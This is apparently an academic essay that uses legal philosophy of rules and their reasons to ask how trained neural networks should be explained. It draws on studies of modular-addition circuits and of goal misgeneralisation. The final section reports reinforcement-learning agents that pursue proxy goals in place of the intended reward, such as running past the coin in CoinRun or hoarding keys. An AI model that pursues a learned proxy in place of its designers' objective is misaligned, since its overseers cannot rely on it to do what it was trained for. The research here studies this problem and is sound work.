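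Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) apply the idea of a reason directly to networks. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, they compute a "reasons vector" for each neuron, which they use to measure how strongly the neuron supports a claim, such as that an image shows the digit 2. These reasons are closer to reasons for belief than to reasons for action. They could help us describe what a neuron's activity supports, as a forecast supports believing that it will rain. But the dispute between Raz and Hass is about reasons for action, and a neuron can support "this is a 2" without anything like a rule that requires the network to give that answer.

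A reason can justify an action without having caused it. On Hass's view, preventing collisions can justify the driver's stop even if she has never thought about why the law exists. It would then be odd to call preventing collisions her motive, though it may well explain why there is a law for her to follow. The maze agent's case is nearly the reverse, because the positions of the training exits helped cause its habit of turning right but don't justify a right turn in a maze whose exit is on the left. Even if Hass is right that the justification of a rule carries over to the actions it requires, we can't infer from this whether an explanation of the agent's turn has to mention the training exits.

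## Legal philosophy on when the reasons behind a rule may be left out

A waiter stops a blind customer at a restaurant door because she has a guide dog. If she asks why, he could cite the rule against dogs or say that dogs disturb other diners. Each answer is a *skipped explanation* because it gives either the rule or the reason behind it, but not both. For a barking terrier, either answer would probably be enough. But this dog is quiet and well trained, so the rule applies to it even though the reason doesn't.

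We give explanations like these all the time, and doing otherwise would be tiresome. Several legal philosophers have tried to say when we can leave out the reasons behind a rule.

### Rules that cover too much or too little

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treats rules as generalisations, which can cover both too much and too little. A rule against dogs in a restaurant keeps out well-behaved guide dogs but doesn't keep out bears and pigs. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, he makes the same point about a minimum driving age of 16, since age is only a rough guide to who will drive responsibly. More careful drafting can't fully solve the problem, because even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly today may fit it badly in a situation nobody imagined.

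In the badly fitting cases, the outcome depends on how people treat the rule. A waiter who treats "no dogs" as a rule of thumb, as on Rawls's summary view, will let the guide dog in. Another waiter may turn it away simply because it is a dog. For him the generalisation is *entrenched*, which means that he takes it as a reason to act even where acting on it does nothing for the diners. On Schauer's account, only an entrenched generalisation is a rule in the full sense, so "no dogs" could be a rule in one restaurant and a rule of thumb in another.

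The two waiters would both turn away a barking terrier, so we could tell them apart only by seeing how they treated a guide dog or a pig. The maze agent that always turns right and the agent that looks for the exit both turn right in every maze with the exit on the right, so those mazes wouldn't let us tell them apart either.

Schauer also suggests a way to measure how much a rule constrains someone, which is the share of cases where it leads to a different result from the one they would have reached without it. "Do not eat bats" is a very specific rule, but it hardly constrains most people. We can borrow this measure for the maze agent by comparing "turn right" with "go to the exit", which differ in only 5 of the 100 training mazes. (The agent had no judgement of its own for the heuristic to override, so this stretches Schauer's idea.)

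One reason to follow a rule even where it doesn't serve its purpose is that the waiter doesn't have to judge the temperament of every dog. Another, which Schauer emphasises, is that rules determine who gets to decide. A police officer who can ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour decides how fast a car was going, but not how fast is too fast. An officer whose only instruction is to "ensure safe driving" decides both. Lawmakers who don't trust officers to make the second decision may prefer a fixed limit, even though officers will sometimes penalise people who were driving safely.

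The main objection is that following an entrenched rule may be no different from carefully weighing reasons. Greenawalt (1997) explains in *The Nature of Rules and the Meaning of Meaning* that Schauer doesn't think rules are absolute. They exert some pressure beyond their justifications, but very strong reasons can override them. If the waiter's kitchen were on fire and the only way out for the customer and her dog was through the dining room, he should let them through. But then he seems to need to look at the reasons in every case to find out whether it is an exception. The legal theorist Duncan Kennedy made this argument about judges, saying that if a judge may refuse to follow a rule even once, any case could be that one.

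Postema (1991), in *Positivism, I Presume?*, concludes that Schauer's preferred model, in which rules have force unless a strong enough reason overrides them, can't be distinguished from what Schauer calls *rule-sensitive particularism*. Under that approach, people weigh all the reasons each time, including the benefits of having a rule. According to Greenawalt, Schauer allows that someone following a rule may glance at the other reasons, but only to check that none is overwhelming. A waiter enforcing a no-dogs rule can check for a fire without considering whether a particular dog is likely to bark. The two approaches therefore seem to differ in how the waiter thinks, although the difference may have little effect on which dogs he lets in.

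We can test this in a network by moving the exit. If the turn never changes, the agent isn't weighing anything. A more complicated network might turn right unless the exit was only two steps away on the left, and whether to call "turn right" its rule would then be a matter of taste.

### No vehicles in the park

Schauer's account assumes that we can tell what a rule covers before we ask what it is for. Two legal philosophers, H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller, argued about this in 1958, using a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. Hart thought the rule plainly covered a car. He called such clear cases the rule's *core* and the doubtful ones, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, its *penumbra*. A judge can just apply the rule in the core but has to think about what it ought to cover in the penumbra. Hart was arguing against the legal realists, who he thought exaggerated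 the law's uncertainty because they spent so much time on difficult appeals.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the car is an easy case only because we already have some idea of the rule's purpose. The rule might be there to keep the park quiet or to protect people out for a stroll, and a noisy car would be bad for both. Fuller then imagined that local patriots wanted to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. He thought that nobody could say whether the truck was in the core of the rule or the penumbra without asking what the rule was meant to achieve.

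Fuller seems to be wrong about the car. Suppose a sign forbids green hats in the park on Tuesdays. Most visitors would not know why, but they would know whether they were wearing a green hat and whether it was Tuesday. Schauer (2008) gives a similar example from experience in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. An American lawyer who knows nothing about corporate insolvency can still understand much of a New Zealand statute about it on a first reading. If words had meaning only in light of a particular purpose and occasion, we couldn't understand sentences we had never seen.

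The truck is a better example for Fuller, but it doesn't show that the rule's content depends on its purpose. Schauer points out that if the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have thought the rule was relevant. The truck is a problem because it *is* a vehicle. The wording gives a clear answer, and the answer is silly. (It is slightly less clear than Fuller needed, since a truck that can no longer move may not count as a vehicle.)

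Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who dozed off sitting upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a late train. The other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and let the first go would be disloyal to the law. Whatever the answer, we can see that the passenger was asleep without knowing why the law exists, but we need to know its purpose to see why fining him would be unreasonable.

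Some rules have no clear core. If the law tells drivers only to keep to a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed, nobody can apply it without some idea of what makes a speed unreasonable. Schauer thinks Hart and Fuller would have disagreed very little about rules like this, except over what to call the considerations a judge would use.

In his 2008 blog post *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, Tamanaha saw what looked like a strong consensus on Hart's side. But Hart had conceded in 1983 that a legal system could use a rule's purpose, instead of its wording, to separate the rule's core from its penumbra. The truck could then go in the park. On this later view, people can state what a rule covers without referring to its purpose, and whether judges should stop there is up to the legal system. Schauer argues that a system may have good reasons to make them stop there, because judges and officials who can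 rewrite rules in pursuit of the best result will sometimes be mistaken about what that result is.

### Exceptions that nobody can list

Hart also thought that we could never list all of a rule's exceptions in advance, which makes it harder to leave out the reasons behind the rule. For example, you may break a promise to visit a friend if you find someone dangerously ill who needs your help. Hart thought that a rule ending in "unless..." was still a rule, but Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, asks how we could complete it. A list would miss some exceptions, and "unless there is a reason not to" would make the rule trivial.

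Holton's solution is to add a clause called "That's it". For killing, the rule becomes

if x is a killing, and That's it, then x is wrong

"That's it" means that no other true rule, combined with further facts about the case, would overturn this verdict. If the killing was in self-defence, there is such a rule, so the clause is false and the original rule doesn't give a verdict. If the killing wasn't necessary for the defence, a further rule may overturn that exception, and so on. A particular killing is wrong if none of the possible exceptions in fact applies to it, even if we can't list them all. Holton treats theft the same way. A person who dishonestly takes someone else's property and means to keep it is guilty of theft if That's it, but not if someone forced him to do it.

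When we explain a verdict by citing a rule, we also imply that nothing else about the case would have changed the verdict. If that is true, leaving out the reasons behind the rule is harmless.

We may be unable to find out whether it is true. Holton reports that the philosopher John Horty, who works on formal models of reasoning, objected to a similar proposal because nobody could check an open-ended set of exceptions. Holton replies that these rules are meant to justify decisions, not to serve as a procedure for reaching them, and that a justification can be adequate without being certain. He accepts that judges may often reach a verdict by some other route and then construct the argument for it, as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt believes people do with moral judgements. The rule in a judge's written opinion may therefore justify the decision very well but explain little about how the judge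 reached it.

Another worry is that judges who can always find a new exception aren't bound by rules at all. Holton thinks judges are bound partly by shared attitudes about which exceptions are legitimate. In 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that it had to follow its own past decisions, and in 1966 it announced that it would depart from them when that seemed right. The 1898 ruling could hardly have bound judges who didn't already respect past rulings.

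Unlike "killing is wrong", "the maze agent always turns right" is a simple universal claim. Holton notes that such a claim can't have exceptions, only counterexamples, so a single left turn would prove it false. Descriptions of larger networks are often closer to Holton's rules, because researchers know that a heuristic usually holds but can't list everything that would make the network depart from it. However, a judge can create a new exception by deciding a case, whereas a trained network's weights already fix what it will do with every input. Researchers who suspect that a feature of a maze affects the agent's behaviour can test this by adding the feature and running the network.

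### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on its reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that leaving out the reasons for a rule can be an achievement. Suppose one member of the park's council wants to keep the park quiet and another wants to keep children safe. They disagree about which matters more, but both vote for "no vehicles". Sunstein called this an *incompletely theorised agreement*. He thought much of the law worked this way, with judges agreeing on a result or a fairly modest principle while disagreeing about the deeper theory behind it. This lets people who disagree about fundamental matters settle their disputes and treat one another with respect.

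If someone invents a car that is silent but as dangerous as any other, the member who wanted quiet might make an exception for it, but the member who wanted safety would not. Their agreement on the wording doesn't help them decide. Ronald Dworkin argued against Sunstein that a judge can't decide in advance to avoid deeper theory, because somebody may always challenge a modest principle with an argument that only deeper theory can answer. Sunstein could reply that most cases never get that far, which is probably true, but then his strategy works only in cases where nobody raises such a challenge.

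Two training objectives can likewise support the same heuristic, as with the designer who rewarded exits and the one who rewarded walls. If both designers moved the exits and kept training, their agents would begin to learn different things, so it would then matter which designer had trained an agent.

Mark Greenberg makes nearly the opposite demand in his 2004 article *How Facts Make Law*. The content of the law depends on ordinary facts, such as how legislators voted and what judges decided, but the same facts could support different laws. When a legislature passes the park rule, for example, the resulting law could be that no vehicle may enter, or that nothing may enter that would spoil what the legislators wanted to protect. Greenberg argues that something must make it intelligible why the facts produce one law and not the other, and that this must consist of reasons. A statute can't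 by itself settle how statutes contribute to the content of the law. He concludes that facts about what is valuable must help to determine what the law is.

Many legal positivists, who think that the law ultimately depends on social facts, would resist this conclusion. They can say that statutes affect the law as they do because judges and other officials treat them that way, whether or not it is a good way to treat them. Greenberg would answer that the behaviour of officials is one more fact, and that we still need to know why it should affect the law as it does. Positivists may think that we have to stop asking for reasons somewhere, and that what officials accept is a natural place to stop.

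Applying Greenberg's demand to a neural network would be a mistake, because training produces the weights by a causal process, and nothing guarantees that the result will make sense as a response to reasons. For example, no reason would make the maze agent's wobble before the fork intelligible. If we find that a mechanism makes sense in light of the training objective, we have learned a fact about that network that could have been otherwise.

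### Three conditions, tried on the maze agent

These arguments suggest three conditions under which citing a rule without its reasons isn't enough. Applying these conditions to the maze agent goes beyond what the legal philosophers argued.

**The case is one where following the rule no longer serves the reasons behind it.** The guide dog and the sleeping passenger are both examples. If the waiter treats "No dogs" as entrenched, the rule explains why he acted as he did. It doesn't by itself justify his action, because the customer can fairly ask why he should apply the rule to a dog that won't disturb anyone. Similarly, in the left-exit maze, "It turns right at every fork" explains the turn, but not why an agent that did so well in training ended up against a wall. To explain that, we need to add that 95 of the 100 training exits were on the right. This condition therefore shows that the heuristic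 doesn't fully explain the *failure*, but it doesn't show that the heuristic is an incomplete explanation of the movement.

**The question is why the rule exists.** "You have to be 16" answers a 15-year-old who asks why she can't drive, but not one who asks why the age is 16. This condition is the easiest to apply to the maze agent, but the two answers would differ. Someone defending the driving age would cite reasons, such as the number of accidents younger drivers would cause. The answer for the agent would also include causes that aren't reasons for turning right, such as the network's early difficulty in detecting exits.

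**Some rules have terms that nobody can apply without knowing the rule's purpose.** A "reasonable" speed was the clearest example. "Turn right at every fork" can also be unclear, for instance if the designer builds a maze with a junction where three paths lead off. What the agent does there depends on whether the unit that responds to forks also responds to three-way junctions, and the heuristic's purpose has no influence on that. We should therefore look at the circuit or run the agent. Fuller would tell us to ask what the rule is for, but that would be bad advice about a network, because the rule is for reaching exits and we might then expect the agent to take whichever path leads to one.

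The problem with terms does arise for *our descriptions* of networks. If a researcher reports that an agent "takes the most promising path", we can't use this to predict anything until we know what makes a path promising. We could use the objective to define the term, if promising paths are those likely to lead to an exit. But the researcher could also describe the paths directly, for instance as wide and well lit, and the description would then no longer need the objective. Where no such direct description is available, the explanation does depend on the objective.

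Citing only the reasons behind a heuristic goes wrong more often than citing only the heuristic. "It turned right because training rewarded it for reaching exits" sounds acceptable in any of the 95 training mazes with the exit on the right. But it suggests that the agent was responding to the exit and would have gone left if the exit had been on the left, which is false in all 95. The explanation therefore gives us a wrong idea of what the agent will do next, whereas one that left out the exits would only lose some information about the agent's history.

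### What AI alignment has taken from legal philosophy

Researchers who try to make AI systems act on human values have begun to borrow from these debates. Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a language model's training data to the precedents that guide a judge. Both leave several answers open in a new case, so the model or judge needs something else, such as a value or a principle, to choose between them. Caputo connects Dworkin's theory, in which judges interpret the law in light of principles, with Constitutional AI, which trains a model using a written list of principles. Sunstein's work on reasoning by analogy corresponds to a method that gives a model a collection of decided cases.

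Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey this kind of research in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They divide it into work on getting AI systems to comply with the content of laws, adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide how systems decide, and using legal concepts as a model for making systems reliable and trustworthy. One choice they list for designers is whether a system should interpret legal rules by their wording or by their purpose, which is close to what Hart and Fuller argued about.

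All three kinds of work concern how an AI system should behave, not how to explain what a trained network has done. A designer might want a system to follow the purpose of the park rule, and train it on thousands of examples in which war memorials may enter and delivery vans may not. If the system then lets in a tank on a pedestal, it may have used the rule's purpose or learned that things on pedestals are allowed.

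## Whether the objective determines which mechanism is learned

The tank on its pedestal shows that the same training can leave open what a system has learned. We could explain a network's mechanism by naming its training objective if that objective always produced the same mechanism, but if many mechanisms serve the objective equally well, something else must explain which one the network learned.

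Modular addition is a good task for testing whether the objective determines which mechanism a network learns. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, divide by a fixed number p and keep the remainder, so 3 + 4 modulo 5 is 2. There are only p² possible problems, so a network could in principle memorise the answers.

### Adding by going round a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible problems. The network soon solved all the training problems but did badly on the rest. It took about 10,000 passes through the training problems to solve nearly all the others. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

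When Nanda and colleagues examined the trained weights, they found that the network turns numbers into angles. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the *frequency*. With k = 1 the numbers go once round the circle in order, and with k = 2 they go round twice. The network combines the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b, and then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

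score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The sum runs over a handful of frequencies. A cosine has its highest value, 1, when its angle is a whole number of turns, and for the right answer this happens at every frequency. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| Score with k = 2 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
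| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone would give the right answer, 2, the highest score. Together they give it a much larger lead, because the wrong answers that score fairly well at one frequency score badly at the other.

With p = 113 there are 56 different frequencies, and the network used five of them. Cosines at those five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing any one of the five from the scores raised the loss considerably, whereas removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues identified the ten patterns of neuron activity that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. Keeping only those patterns halved the loss, and removing only them made the network do worse than random guessing. This is strong evidence that the formula describes what the network does, since the researchers could use it to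 identify which parts they could remove.

The formula gives the right answer to every problem, so the mechanism isn't a heuristic like the maze agent's. But we can still ask whether the objective explains why the network has this mechanism.

### The account from the objective

A network could get all the training problems right either by memorising them or by using the circle, so getting them right can't explain why the network ended up with the circle. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks did not grok.

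This pressure often appears as a penalty added to the loss, so we could count it as part of the objective. If we do, the explanation "it was trained to add" omits the part of the objective that determined which mechanism the network learned.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, tried to derive the mechanism from a penalised loss of this kind:

L_λ(θ) = (average loss on the problems) + λ‖θ‖^r

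Here ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the weights, r is a fixed positive number, and λ sets how heavily training penalises large weights. The analysis relies on an earlier theorem that, as λ shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest penalised loss approach the largest possible *margin* for their weight size. A network's margin is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, on the problem where this difference is smallest.

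The example with p = 5 shows why a large margin favours using many frequencies. With only k = 1, the right answer leads by 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. If the network splits the same total strength equally between both frequencies, it halves the totals in the table. The right answer then scores 1 and every wrong answer scores −0.25, a lead of 1.25.

Morwani and colleagues proved that in any network with the largest possible margin, each neuron in use responds to the numbers as a wave of a single frequency, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron. They also point out that other networks can solve every problem without this wave structure. They attribute training's failure to produce those networks to their smaller margins.

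This is close to what someone who explains mechanisms by objectives would hope for, but the proof makes several assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer with at least 4(p − 1) neurons.
- Each neuron squares its input. This is convenient because the square of cos x + cos y contains the product of the two cosines, which the network needs in order to add angles.
- Training uses all p² problems, where Nanda and colleagues used 30% of them.
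- The penalty uses an unusual measure of weight size, which cubes the length of each neuron's list of weights, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root.

When Morwani and colleagues trained networks that met these conditions, the networks approached the predicted margin and almost every neuron had a single frequency. With a more common type of neuron and an ordinary penalty, a typical neuron still had about 90% of its strength at one frequency, so the result can hold approximately outside its assumptions. It does not hold for Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which used five frequencies where the result would lead us to expect all 56.

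The proof also concerns the networks with the lowest penalised loss and doesn't show that gradient descent will reach them. In the toy mazes, training never reached the best agent. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) similarly says that although waves can solve modular addition, training won't necessarily discover them. It criticises an earlier theoretical analysis for assuming that waves are the right way to describe the weights, and tries to explain how the waves arise from statistical patterns in the training problems.

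### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the same task can produce different algorithms. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied a part called *attention*, which lets a network adjust how much it draws on each input. Attention gives the network a way to multiply, and adding angles requires multiplication. With ordinary attention, they found the method Nanda and colleagues had described and named it the *Clock*.

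When they fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, they found what they called the *Pizza*. The network takes the point halfway between a and b, which lies inside the circle like a piece of pepperoni, and works out which slice of the pizza it is in. For each frequency, the score is roughly

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the halfway point's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The Pizza therefore gives the right answer a lower score when a and b are far apart on the circle. With k = 1, the first factor is 0.809 for 3 + 4 modulo 5 and 0.309 for 0 + 2, which has the same answer. The Clock would give the right answer a score of 1 in both cases.

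If two numbers lie almost opposite each other on a circle, their halfway point is near the centre, where all the slices meet. The Pizza network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a Clock network with the same number.

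They then trained many networks with attention rates between 0 (fixed) and 1 (ordinary). Those with low rates mostly used the Pizza and those with high rates the Clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. In wider networks the change came at a higher attention rate. All the networks they compared answered every test problem correctly, so their accuracy didn't indicate which algorithm they used.

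Many networks didn't appear to use either method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a complicated three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later analysis.

### One algorithm or several

If Zhong and colleagues are right, knowing that a network learned to add modulo 59 doesn't tell us how it adds. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later disputed this in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), which compared one of the original Clock networks with one of the original Pizza networks. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the shape that each group's inputs formed across all the problems. In both networks the shape was a flat disc, and two dimensions accounted for more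 than 99% of the variation.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which problem activated each neuron most. The patterns were nearly the same whether or not the attention was fixed. In both types of network, neurons tended to respond most strongly when a and b were equal or close, which Zhong and colleagues had considered typical of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

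They did find a different shape in networks that receive the two numbers side by side, with no step that adds their representations together. The inputs to these networks' neurons form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. But flattening the torus in a certain way produces the disc, so they regard both as versions of one solution.

This makes it hard to argue that the Clock and the Pizza are completely separate algorithms. However, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza network's output scores depended much more on the distance between a and b than the Clock network's did. The newer argument also assumes that each neuron responds as a single wave, so its implications are less clear for networks that don't arrange the numbers in circles.

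McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, look for what the networks share at a more abstract level. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to use in this way, but the networks do something similar with frequencies. In the table above, k = 1 gives positive scores to the answers 1, 2 and 3, and k = 2 gives them to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in both groups. (The heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B also narrow down an answer together.)

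On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to carry out the same abstract algorithm, just as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. This description is specific enough to test, unlike "it finds the right answer", which fits every network that solves the task. It implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of p, and McCracken and colleagues found this in several kinds of network. They also replaced the neurons in some networks with simple waves, and those networks still got every problem right.

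Whether one objective led to one mechanism depends partly on how finely we describe mechanisms. Most of the networks that researchers have analysed combine waves of several frequencies, but they differ in how many frequencies they use and in what shape their neurons' inputs form.

### What else selects the mechanism

Keeping the objective the same while changing something else can show what the objective leaves open. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) did this by changing the learning rule, which turns the loss into changes in the weights. The training problems, starting weights, loss and other settings stayed the same. The only change was to how training divides credit among the neurons, so that every neuron received the same amount without changing the direction of its update. The networks still used waves to add, but the computation ranged from concentrated in a small part of the network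 to spread over nearly all of it. Making the change after a network had grokked also spread the computation out, without affecting its accuracy on test problems. The loss therefore can't explain why an ordinary network concentrates the computation in a small circuit.

The waves themselves may depend more on the task and the type of network than on the details of training. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) trained a two-layer network on modular addition using an algorithm other than ordinary gradient descent, and the network's weights also formed waves.

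Architecture affects the number of frequencies a network uses. McCracken and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer uses all the frequencies if it receives each number as a separate input, as in Morwani and colleagues' theorem. It uses far fewer if it has another layer or learns its own representation of the numbers. This probably explains why Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which learns its own representations, uses five. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why these changes have this effect, even for a task as simple as modular addition.

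The amount of data and the starting weights also affect which mechanism a network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes research that explains grokking as a competition between memorising and the general method. Memorising needs larger weights as the number of training problems grows, while the general method needs weights of about the same size however many problems there are. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising after further training on a much smaller set of problems. Other researchers were able to produce or remove grokking by changing the size of the starting weights.

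The objective doesn't explain which five frequencies Nanda and colleagues' network used. When p is prime, we can multiply every number by the same amount, modulo p, and get the same set of addition problems with the numbers relabelled. This relabelling can turn any frequency into any other, so the full set of problems doesn't favour frequency 14, which the network used, over 15, which it didn't. Something random, such as the starting weights or the choice of training problems, must have determined the frequencies. Zhong and colleagues guessed that the circles in their Pizza network began as "lottery tickets", parts of the network that happened to start with useful weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since described such a lottery during training mathematically.

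Asking why a network does one thing rather than another makes it easier to say what the objective explains. The penalty on large weights explains much of why the network combines waves rather than memorising answers, given enough training problems. The network learned to add rather than multiply because the loss rewarded correct sums. But explaining why it uses five frequencies rather than 56 requires mentioning the architecture, and explaining why one of them is 14 requires mentioning chance.

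### From small networks to large ones

Drawing conclusions about language models from these results is risky. Every modular addition problem has an exact answer, and the set of problems is perfectly symmetrical. Morwani and colleagues use this symmetry in their proof, but ordinary text has no similar symmetry. Their result also concerns networks that get every training problem right by a clear margin, whereas a language model can't predict every next word because many sentences could continue in several ways.

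Nanda and colleagues warn that their network solved one simple task with one circuit, and that understanding it took a lot of manual work. Larger models use more and bigger circuits to solve harder tasks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* expects a theory of realistic networks to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. If so, theories of small, handcrafted networks may well fail for realistic ones.

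A large network has room for more ways to do the same thing, and may use several at once. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that if small networks really learned unrelated circuits for the same task, a language model might contain many such circuits, which would make it very hard to interpret. But harder tasks may leave fewer possible mechanisms, as Cao and Yamins argue. We can't tell from modular addition which effect is larger, because it is a single easy task.

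To explain one of a language model's mechanisms by its training objective, a researcher must likewise show that the alternatives would have scored worse or that training would not have reached them. Morwani and colleagues needed several pages of mathematics to show that the alternatives would have scored worse, even for a network with one hidden layer.

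## Whether the objective guides the network while it acts

The penalty on large weights helps explain why a network learned to add with waves, but the penalty plays no part when the trained network adds 3 and 4. Other networks may be different. If an agent uses an internally represented objective to choose its output, that objective is one of the causes of its current behaviour, and an explanation that omits it is missing part of the mechanism.

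One way to test whether the objective guides the network is to create a situation, as in the left-exit maze, where following the heuristic and pursuing the objective would lead to different actions. The agent turned right in that maze, so the exit wasn't guiding it. If it had turned left, we could have ruled out "turn right", but we couldn't have concluded that its goal was to reach the exit. Perhaps daylight comes in through the exits and the agent just heads for the brighter path. An agent that does aim for exits may also go the wrong way if it can't see them, so a wrong turn doesn't prove that it lacks that goal.

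We can also look inside the network for a representation of the objective and alter it. Suppose we changed the activations that encode the exit's position, and the agent then headed for the new position. We would know that the agent uses those activations. But it might still represent the exit without representing the reward for reaching it.

### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a video game that generates a new level each time. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere within reach. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They still handled the enemies and obstacles competently,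 so the new levels hadn't simply confused them.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end hit it more often than that. The coin may therefore have had some influence on them, and "it runs right and ignores the coin" is probably a little too simple a description.

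Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and a larger share reduced it further. An agent that always ran to the end would lose at most about 2% of the available reward on that mixture, and this was apparently enough to change what it learned. But the size of the loss can't be the only factor, because the cheese-seeking mice kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large part of the maze.

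The researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, to test whether it had learned "move right" or "move to the wall". The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. The training method also used a *critic*, an output that estimates future reward and helps to adjust the agent's choices. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the agent ran through the wall, the estimate typically peaked just before the wall and then fell. Even the critic, which has to predict reward, had learned a substitute for the objective, and its substitute was different from the agent's.

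In another game, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed this ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. An agent that was trying to open chests and had learned what keys are for would be unlikely to behave this way.

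These results depend partly on chance. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze with the yellow line, and traced their preference for yellow to a single colour channel in the image. Changing only the random seed used in training could change the preference. The reward stayed the same, so it can't explain the difference.

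A tree-cutting game shows how an agent's behaviour can change while the reward stays the same. The agent is rewarded for chopping down trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to keep seven or eight alive. The agent never stops learning. At first it chopped trees no matter how few were left, and only later did it learn to chop when more than six remained. Researchers ran the game 256 times and reliably saw this change. Someone predicting the agent's early behaviour from its reward would have expected it to leave enough trees standing. If training had stopped during that early stage, the agent would presumably have kept chopping down the last trees.

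### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

Agents can also get a low reward because they no longer do anything sensible. To separate this from pursuing the wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compared two probabilities for τ, the path an agent takes in the new situation:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here p_agt is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward R, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing. p_dev is the probability of the path if the agent is following a fixed rule d that doesn't pursue anything, averaged over such rules. The weights η represent how plausible each reward or rule was to begin with. If the agent gets little of the real reward but p_agt is higher than p_dev, the researchers say the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

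One test of the method used paths through a small grid. For a path that led to where the goal had been during training, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path came from something pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a path from a program that had memorised a route and got lost when it started from a different square.

This method can show that an agent moves as if it had a goal, but not that it encodes one. It also needs a fairly complicated path. The maze agent makes a single choice between left and right, and "it always turns right" is already about as short as a description needs to be. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make this objection to an earlier method of the same type. They add that a method that considers only what a system actually does could mistake a lucky accident for a goal. For example, a rock that happens to be the right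 size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it has no goal.

### Whether the policy would have been different

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adopt a different policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

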